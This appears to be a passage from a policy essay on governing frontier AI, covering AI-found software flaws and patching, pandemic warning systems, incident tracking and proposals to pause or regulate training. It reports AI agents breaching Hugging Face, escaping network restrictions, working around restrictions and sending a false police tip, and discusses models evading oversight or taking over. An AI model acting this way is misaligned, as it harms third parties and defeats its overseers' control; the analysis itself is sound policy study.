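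Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. When worms spread across the early internet, companies built safer operating systems, paid people to report flaws and improved how they distributed updates. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the change was painful and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

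This is fairly good evidence that society can cope with powerful tools for finding flaws, but AI models can do more than the older tools. An attacker who found a flaw with an older tool usually still needed considerable skill to exploit it, whereas GLM-5.3 can also write the attack.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software is also the clearest example of an adaptation buffer in use. A flaw remains dangerous until developers write a fix, called a patch, and users install it. Defenders therefore have to find and patch flaws before attackers get models good enough to find them.

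In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use an early version of Mythos. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the project began with 12 technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By 22 May the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

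Patching has been slow. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by November and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

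These figures probably overstate the backlog. Anthropic may not hear about every fix, and it has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. It has made only 7,349 public, though 217 is still only 3% of those. Some reports are also wrong about the danger. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, accepted fewer than half of 34 published reports as real vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complains that the company won't release enough detail for outsiders to judge its data, and disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

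The slowest step seems to be human judgement. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl's developers take hours to days to assess a report, while the fix itself is usually quick. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that it used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If each takes one working day, the monthly workload has grown from less than half of one person's time to the full time of more than three people.

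Better sorting of AI bug findings before anyone reports them would help. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. AI can also write patches, but a person still has to decide whether to accept each one. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

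Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The duplicate reports waste developers' time, but they also suggest that attackers with similar models would find those flaws too. Fixing them is therefore more useful than fixing flaws that only one researcher could have found.

### How much time defenders have

Developers traditionally keep a security flaw secret until a patch is ready. This is hard for open-source developers, because their code is public and a fix can reveal the flaw before users have installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn these fixes into working attacks, and that developers therefore have to release patches faster.

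The journalist Nicole Perlroth puts the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at minus seven days, according to The Daily Jagran's *Tech Outages Spark 'Vulncalypse' Warnings Over Rapid AI Adoption*. This means that attacks typically begin before the flaw is publicly disclosed or patched. An IBM executive quoted in TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* also said the time had become negative.

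Fast patching can still help when the average is negative, because the average can combine two very different groups. If attackers exploit half of the flaws 30 days before a patch exists and the other half 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, yet a company that installs patches within a week still avoids the second half of the attacks. To prevent the first half, defenders would have to find the flaws before attackers do, and early access to a strong model is meant to help them do that.

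### When patches cause outages

In November 2026 Microsoft released fixes for 1,235 flaws, up from 63 in November 2025, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Companies must either install patches quickly and risk breaking something, or test them first and stay vulnerable for longer. In The Business Times's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), one security executive says that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

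That month a series of outages showed how much a faulty change can disrupt, although the evidence that security patches caused them is uneven:

- The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching for the failure of a classified network at the National Security Agency. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, and he said some systems hadn't come back as expected after the repairs.
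- Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, together with a surge in traffic. It said its outage did not stem from AI.
- The longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years began when a newly installed router flooded the air traffic network during the replacement of old cables.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to an Associated Press report retold in HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*. So hurried patching is officially supported as the cause of one failure, and is a plausible but unproven contributor to others. Observer adds that the same overworked staff often have to install patches, replace old systems and launch new AI projects without being told which comes first.

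Companies don't need to rush every security patch. More than 100,000 software flaws became public in 2026, and by November attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Suppose a rushed patch causes an outage at a bank 0.5% of the time, and a patch that staff test first causes one 0.1% of the time. Rushing 1,000 patches would cause five outages on average, and testing them all would cause one. Rushing only the 50 most urgent and testing the rest would cause 1.2. Choosing the right 50 is hard, particularly if AI lets attackers exploit flaws they would previously have ignored.

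### Biological defences

A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, argues that the best defence against AI-assisted biological attacks is the ability to handle pandemics of known viruses, including through vaccines, treatments and early detection. These measures also help against natural outbreaks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which is useful because other laboratory supplies reveal little about a customer's intentions.

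Pacing the development of frontier models may help less in biology than in software, because the most important AI tools for biological design are specialised and relatively cheap to build. However, making a virus still requires skilled laboratory work. In a trial with more than a hundred participants, access to chatbots didn't noticeably improve success at basic laboratory tasks. This result is reassuring about the models tested, but it is weaker evidence about later ones.

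### Where adaptation falls short

Some harms have no good defence yet. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine. Even when a defence arrives in record time, it can be too late for many people. Watson's figures imply that about six million people died of COVID-19 before vaccinations began and more than 11 million in the year that followed. A defence that took 11 months could come too late against a new AI capability that reached attackers in seven months. Toner accepts that a buffer could be too short, or that somebody could suddenly find a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people already have.

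The weakest defenders also have the least money. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, received $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, received $2.4 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). Early access to the best defensive models has gone mainly to selected organisations, much as the first vaccines went mainly to rich countries. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, and admit that resilience requires patient work across many agencies, which the US government isn't good at.

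They answer that restrictions don't remove the need for this work. A government that can't help hospitals install patches now will still have to do so when the restricted capability spreads, and will have less time. They also point out that defences work regardless of who made the attacker's model, which is an advantage over a rule that binds only American companies. This is persuasive about misuse, but it doesn't show that governments will do the work. In July the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and at least five industry projects to help open-source developers appeared within about two months. Few fixes had been recorded by November, which suggests that these efforts still have much to do.

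Adaptation offers much less protection against a model that escapes its developers' control. People normally adapt by suffering some harm, correcting the weakness and checking whether the correction worked. A sufficiently capable model might prevent them from trying again, and unlike a virus or a fixed piece of software, it could study new defences and plan around them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures against a gradual loss of control, such as requiring people to approve important decisions and auditing those that AI makes. These would help if institutions were slowly handing over too much authority, but they wouldn't stop a model that evaded oversight, because it would act without approval.

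Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued that the harm a system can do depends on the power people give it, and that organisations can limit that harm with restricted permissions, monitoring and ways to shut the system down. Well-secured computers would also be harder for an escaped model to take over. But the escapes of OpenAI's agents in September suggest that such limits are hard to enforce, even for a developer with a large security team.

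Toner doesn't extend her argument to the risk from machines more capable than people. She doubts that adaptation will be enough there, because nobody has experience with that problem. She also thinks chip controls are far more realistic for limiting how many developers can train frontier models than for keeping a fixed level of capability from terrorists. Her case against non-proliferation is therefore compatible with a pause in frontier development.

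## Warning, emergency powers and coordination between states

A pause in frontier AI development would require someone to notice a danger, an authority to order a response, and companies and other governments to comply. International health law sets out these steps more fully than any rule on AI does, and COVID-19 tested all of them.

### The alarm of January 2020

The International Health Regulations bind nearly all the world's states, which rewrote them in 2005 after SARS. A government must tell WHO about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also pick up unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government to respond within a day. After consulting a committee of experts, WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issues nonbinding recommendations to governments.

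WHO's emergency committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and couldn't agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had reported 83 cases, according to *COVID-19: Identifying countries with indicators of success in responding to the outbreak*. An independent panel led by two former heads of government later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. If infections were doubling every four days, they would have quadrupled between that meeting and the declaration, then grown about a thousandfold in the 41 days before WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

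The second delay therefore mattered far more than the first. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It found that governments had failed to grasp that the declaration was WHO's highest level of alarm, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). Some governments did nothing until they heard the word "pandemic", which had no legal force under the regulations. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level* tracked 148 governments and found that 80 had begun some response by 12 February, 45 more by 11 March, and 23 only after that. The figure of 80 overstates how much governments had done, because an information campaign or traveller screening was enough to count as a response.

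The panel gave two reasons for the inaction. Most governments didn't appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the danger was uncertain, waiting seemed cheaper than acting. The second reason makes some sense given officials' incentives. Suppose early action costs C and would prevent a loss of H if the threat were real. Acting early is worthwhile when the probability of a real threat exceeds C/H, which is 2% if C is $1 billion and H is $50 billion. But if a government acted on warnings just above that threshold, about 98% of them would be false alarms, and voters would mostly remember those. Officials who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to wait for more certainty than they should.

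### New rules and their first test

WHO couldn't compel countries to act in February 2020, and it still can't. It stressed that it lacks this authority when amendments to the International Health Regulations came into force in September 2025, according to New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupts trade or society. They also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its response, and they set up a committee of member states to help with compliance. Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies* describes the committee as "non-punitive".

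A higher alert level would help if governments ignored the old one because it sounded too mild, but it would do little about the hesitation to issue an alert in the first place. Members considered a lower "early action alert" to address that hesitation, but rejected it. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments altogether, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The United States objected on grounds of sovereignty, although its own proposals in 2022 had started the process.

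WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, in May 2025, but governments can't join it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them. Poorer countries don't want to hand over samples without a guarantee that they will get the resulting vaccines, while richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make that guarantee hard to enforce (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing the annex, more than seven years after the COVID-19 alarm. Sixty governments would then have to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

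An Ebola outbreak has tested the amended regulations. In May 2026 WHO declared an emergency over a strain with no approved vaccine, after the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in one province. WHO decided that the outbreak wasn't a pandemic emergency. It also advised against closing borders, because people would use informal crossings that are harder to monitor (Business Today, *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda*, 2026). Uganda, where two travellers had brought the disease to the capital, had no new cases between 16 July and late August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In the Congo the outbreak kept growing, and by 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

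Both countries got the same warning under the same rules. The Congolese outbreak was much larger from the start and in a region with armed conflict, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two governments. But the warning wasn't enough there even though cases took about a month to double on average, which is slow compared with COVID-19. A warning only helps a country that has the staff, laboratories and access to act on it.

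### What COVID-19 implies for AI

In 2020 AI researchers argued about whether governments' response to the pandemic showed how they would handle advanced AI. The argument began with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find this scenario reassuring because institutions would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, heed warnings and agree that there is a problem.

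Krakovna replied that institutions had all these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them:

- They had experience with SARS, but didn't adapt its lessons to a virus that spreads before symptoms.
- Western governments had at least a month of warning, but most didn't stock up on protective equipment or build up testing.
- People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time had to act before there was a consensus.

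She concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison too pessimistic. He argued that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. Developers can also prevent a dangerous AI system from existing, whereas health authorities can only respond to a new virus. He expected AI to pose fewer new problems than the pandemic had, because the underlying causes of bad behaviour in AI systems should stay much the same as the systems improve. He partly conceded this last point after others objected that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, such as buying masks.

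Matthew Barnett, who also studies AI risk, objected that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus went from irrelevance to crisis within weeks. He argued that slowly improving AI would be doing important work all over the economy long before it became dangerous, and everyone would notice. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 was the better comparison for AI progress over months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 was the better one for progress over years. But she doubted that people who noticed AI would worry about it, since those with a harmless robot at home might conclude that AI in general was harmless.

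In a later comment, Krakovna noted that the British government delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, although it knew by then that early lockdowns work better. But she thought governments reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least on threats that resemble earlier ones.

### The warnings of 2026

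OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, which gives a first chance to check these predictions. Hugging Face reported the attack about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its unreleased models had carried it out, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, then demanded the complete records so that independent researchers could study them, according to Kumail Shah's *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report after its internal review.

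The second warning came from Anthropic, which reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police filed it as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

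Rohin Shah was right that developers can stop. OpenAI halted risky work within weeks of the July breach, whereas nobody can switch off a virus. His view that the problems would stay familiar also seems fairly accurate, since in the September escape at OpenAI an agent again found a gap in its network restrictions. But this repetition casts doubt on his conclusion, because OpenAI had two months to learn from the first case and still relied on a false assumption in the second.

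His point about time looks weaker than it did in 2020. Two months is a short delay if dangerous capabilities are years away. But if Dario Amodei is right that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, taking two months just to notice an incident would use up between a sixth and a third of that time.

Barnett was right that people would notice AI but, as Krakovna predicted, they haven't agreed on what it means. Amodei and President Trump, for example, drew opposite conclusions in September. The events of 2026 also support Shah on the ability of individual companies to act. They don't settle whether governments will do better than in 2020, because the harm so far has been small and a government could reasonably think companies were handling it.

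### Tracking AI incidents like disease

Anthropic's delay also exposes a gap in most reporting rules. A 24-hour deadline like WHO's starts only once somebody has assessed the event, so a company that notices nothing for two months doesn't break it. The health regulations address this by requiring states to maintain the ability to detect outbreaks. A comparable AI rule would require developers to monitor their agents as well as report what they find. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, but a false tip to the police would probably not qualify as critical.

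Even complete reports would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the systems. If self-driving cars have 50% more collisions while driving twice as many miles, each mile has become 25% safer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a remedy from epidemiologists, who often have to act on patchy data. Experts would assign each type of AI incident to one of six phases, much as health agencies distinguish an emerging outbreak from a disease that is always present:

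1. No known cases
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Persistently common, without effective controls
5. Persistently common, but with controls that reduce the harm
6. Rare because controls work

Each phase would call for different measures, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

They tested the idea on self-driving cars, for which California has unusually good data. Companies there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news stories, over 85 months. When they applied the same rules for assigning phases to both sets of data, the results matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. The standard measure of agreement beyond chance is

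(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So news stories were almost useless for judging the phase automatically. A person who knew the industry could do more with them, for example by spotting when a company had started or stopped operating in California. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase and use statistics as one input. That seems sensible, although they did this exercise themselves and already knew how the story ended.

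Their second case is deepfakes, fake images or recordings of real people. Adjusted for media attention and the popularity of the software, the number of incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. The analysis links the change to face-swapping programs such as Roop, but Roop came out only in 2023, so the cause is unclear. The phase label is also debatable. Their full method put the later period in phase five, but they chose phase four because they knew of no measure that had reduced the problem at its root.

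After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving tests at once, and regulators knew which company to contact. Nobody could recall deepfake software from thousands of anonymous users. There was a clear fall in deepfake incidents after one large platform, TikTok, introduced a rule, but not after broad measures such as the EU's AI Act. Similarly, if a warning is issued about an AI model, an order can withdraw the model if it is hosted, but not if its weights have been published.

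Tracking of this kind works best for harms that occur often enough to count. A takeover of the internet by AI agents would be in phase one until it happened. Near misses like the Hugging Face breach are the only data on such dangers, so it matters a great deal that companies report incidents that did little damage. To interpret these reports, outsiders would also need to know how many tasks the agents carried out and how many of those gave them internet access. Only the developers currently have these numbers.

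### Which crises lead to new rules

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible now but may become possible after a crisis. They compared three earlier crises to find out when a crisis makes binding rules possible.

| Crisis | What helped or hindered | What followed |
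|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Losses in all major economies, a fairly clear cause, and central banks with the power to act | Tougher international rules for banks and a new board to monitor the system |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Technical experts whom others trusted, but no international body in charge | Stronger national cyber agencies and little international change |
| COVID-19 | Disputed origins, politicised expertise and a weak WHO | Almost no durable international system |

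WannaCry was malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in a day and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, hadn't installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering a web address that the software checked. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but governments did little together because no institution was responsible for coordinating them.

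Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is undeniable, it hurts all major powers about equally, it falls in a field where people trust the experts, and an institution already exists to handle it. With three cases and four conditions, they can't tell which conditions matter most. COVID-19 hurt every major power badly, so shared harm isn't enough. The condition about institutions also needs qualifying, because WHO existed in 2020 but lacked the powers that central banks had in 2008.

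The Hugging Face breach was a poor candidate by these criteria. The cause was clear once OpenAI had admitted it, and people have some trust in security experts. But both companies were American, so China could treat the breach as an American problem, and no international body had the authority to investigate.

Governments should prepare before a crisis. They could draft treaties in advance, as the United States did with the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, which was ready years before other countries would accept it. They could also decide which events would trigger emergency powers, give their AI security institutes a formal role in a crisis rather than only an advisory one, and agree on procedures for shutting models down. Even people who hope to avoid a crisis have reason to support this work, because drafting takes little effort. But if people might not recover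 from the first real crisis, preparation is a poor substitute for acting earlier.

### What the current proposals would bind

At least four prominent proposals in the second half of 2026 addressed who should control frontier AI. They sound similar but differ greatly in whom they would oblige to act.

| Proposal | Main content | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Nobody |
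| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries and ten companies, by promise only |
| UN Secretary-General's request, 23 November | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nobody until states agree to one |
| Amodei's plan for US law, 30 November | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies, power to block risky training, and a waiting period | Frontier companies, if Congress passes it |

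France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Like a WHO recommendation, the request from UN Secretary-General António Guterres doesn't bind states. Judging by the Pandemic Agreement, a year is very optimistic for a treaty with many members, though a few states could reach a short agreement faster.

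Only Amodei's plan would give a government clear authority to stop a training run. Its most unusual part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The company could continue its research with the older model in the meantime, so it would lose less than the full wait. If the new model makes research k times faster and the wait lasts W days, the next model arrives later by

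W × (1 − 1/k) days,

provided that the work would take longer than the wait. With a wait of 75 days, the delay is about 13 days if the new model speeds up research by 20%, 38 days if it doubles the speed, and 60 days if it multiplies it by five. The rule would therefore cost little now and slow companies more as AI took over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. Enforcing it would be difficult, because evaluators would have to tell whether staff were quietly using the new model to write code or suggest experiments.

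The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the US government already has some power to give orders, but it has no published standard for using that power, and the legal basis is doubtful. WHO, by contrast, has detailed criteria but no power to enforce its advice. Amodei's plan would give the US government's power a firmer basis, but it would not directly affect companies in other countries.

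### Concentrated power, capture and distrust

An authority that can block AI training can also abuse that power, for example by favouring companies that support the government or letting the state keep the strongest models for itself. Emergency powers are hard to take back. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree with no time limit. That law lapsed in June, but his government kept similar powers for years, later citing the war in Ukraine.

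Supporters of control answer that power over AI is already concentrated, since the heads of a few companies decide what to build and when it is safe. This is true but only partly reassuring, because companies compete with one another and can't imprison people. Limiting the authority's powers is a better answer. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them, and a ban on a training run could expire the same way. A law could also require the authority to publish its conditions for issuing an order, let companies appeal to a court, and have a separate body test the models. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want governments to define triggers in advance, subject to democratic control. But a danger that nobody foresaw might not meet any published condition.

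David Sacks, who had already accused Amodei of wanting to hold back newer rivals, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic would help shape rules that a new rival would have to pay to follow. But the waiting period would set back the company with the strongest model the most, and rules that apply only to frontier models would not affect most start-ups. Whether the plan protects Anthropic depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

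Regulatory capture could also happen in a way Sacks's objection doesn't cover. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. A regulator that gets all its information from these companies may come to see the risks as they do. Evaluators inside the companies would reduce this problem if the government or an independent fund paid them, but might worsen it if they relied on the companies for future contracts.

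Distrust between rivals is the hardest of these problems. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. During COVID-19, both governments wanted to stop the virus, but they blamed each other while it spread.

An agreement to report accidents would need much less trust than a pause, and the Cold War offers a good precedent. When the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, governments including the Soviet Union and the United States adopted a treaty that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It didn't require them to reveal weapon designs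 or give up reactors. They were able to negotiate it at the IAEA, which already existed.

AI incidents are harder to detect from abroad than radiation, though a victim can sometimes report them, as Hugging Face did. Governments would also need a reason to report honestly. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, which punished South Africa for reporting quickly. A country that reports a dangerous AI capability might likewise face restrictions, or give its rivals a hint about how to build it. It would probably want something in return, such as early access to security patches, much as poorer countries want vaccines in return for pathogen samples.

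Alerts would give rival governments evidence about the same dangers and some practice in dealing with each other before they had to negotiate anything harder, though alerts alone wouldn't slow AI development. The Paris Call includes a promise of this kind, but neither the United States nor China has signed it.
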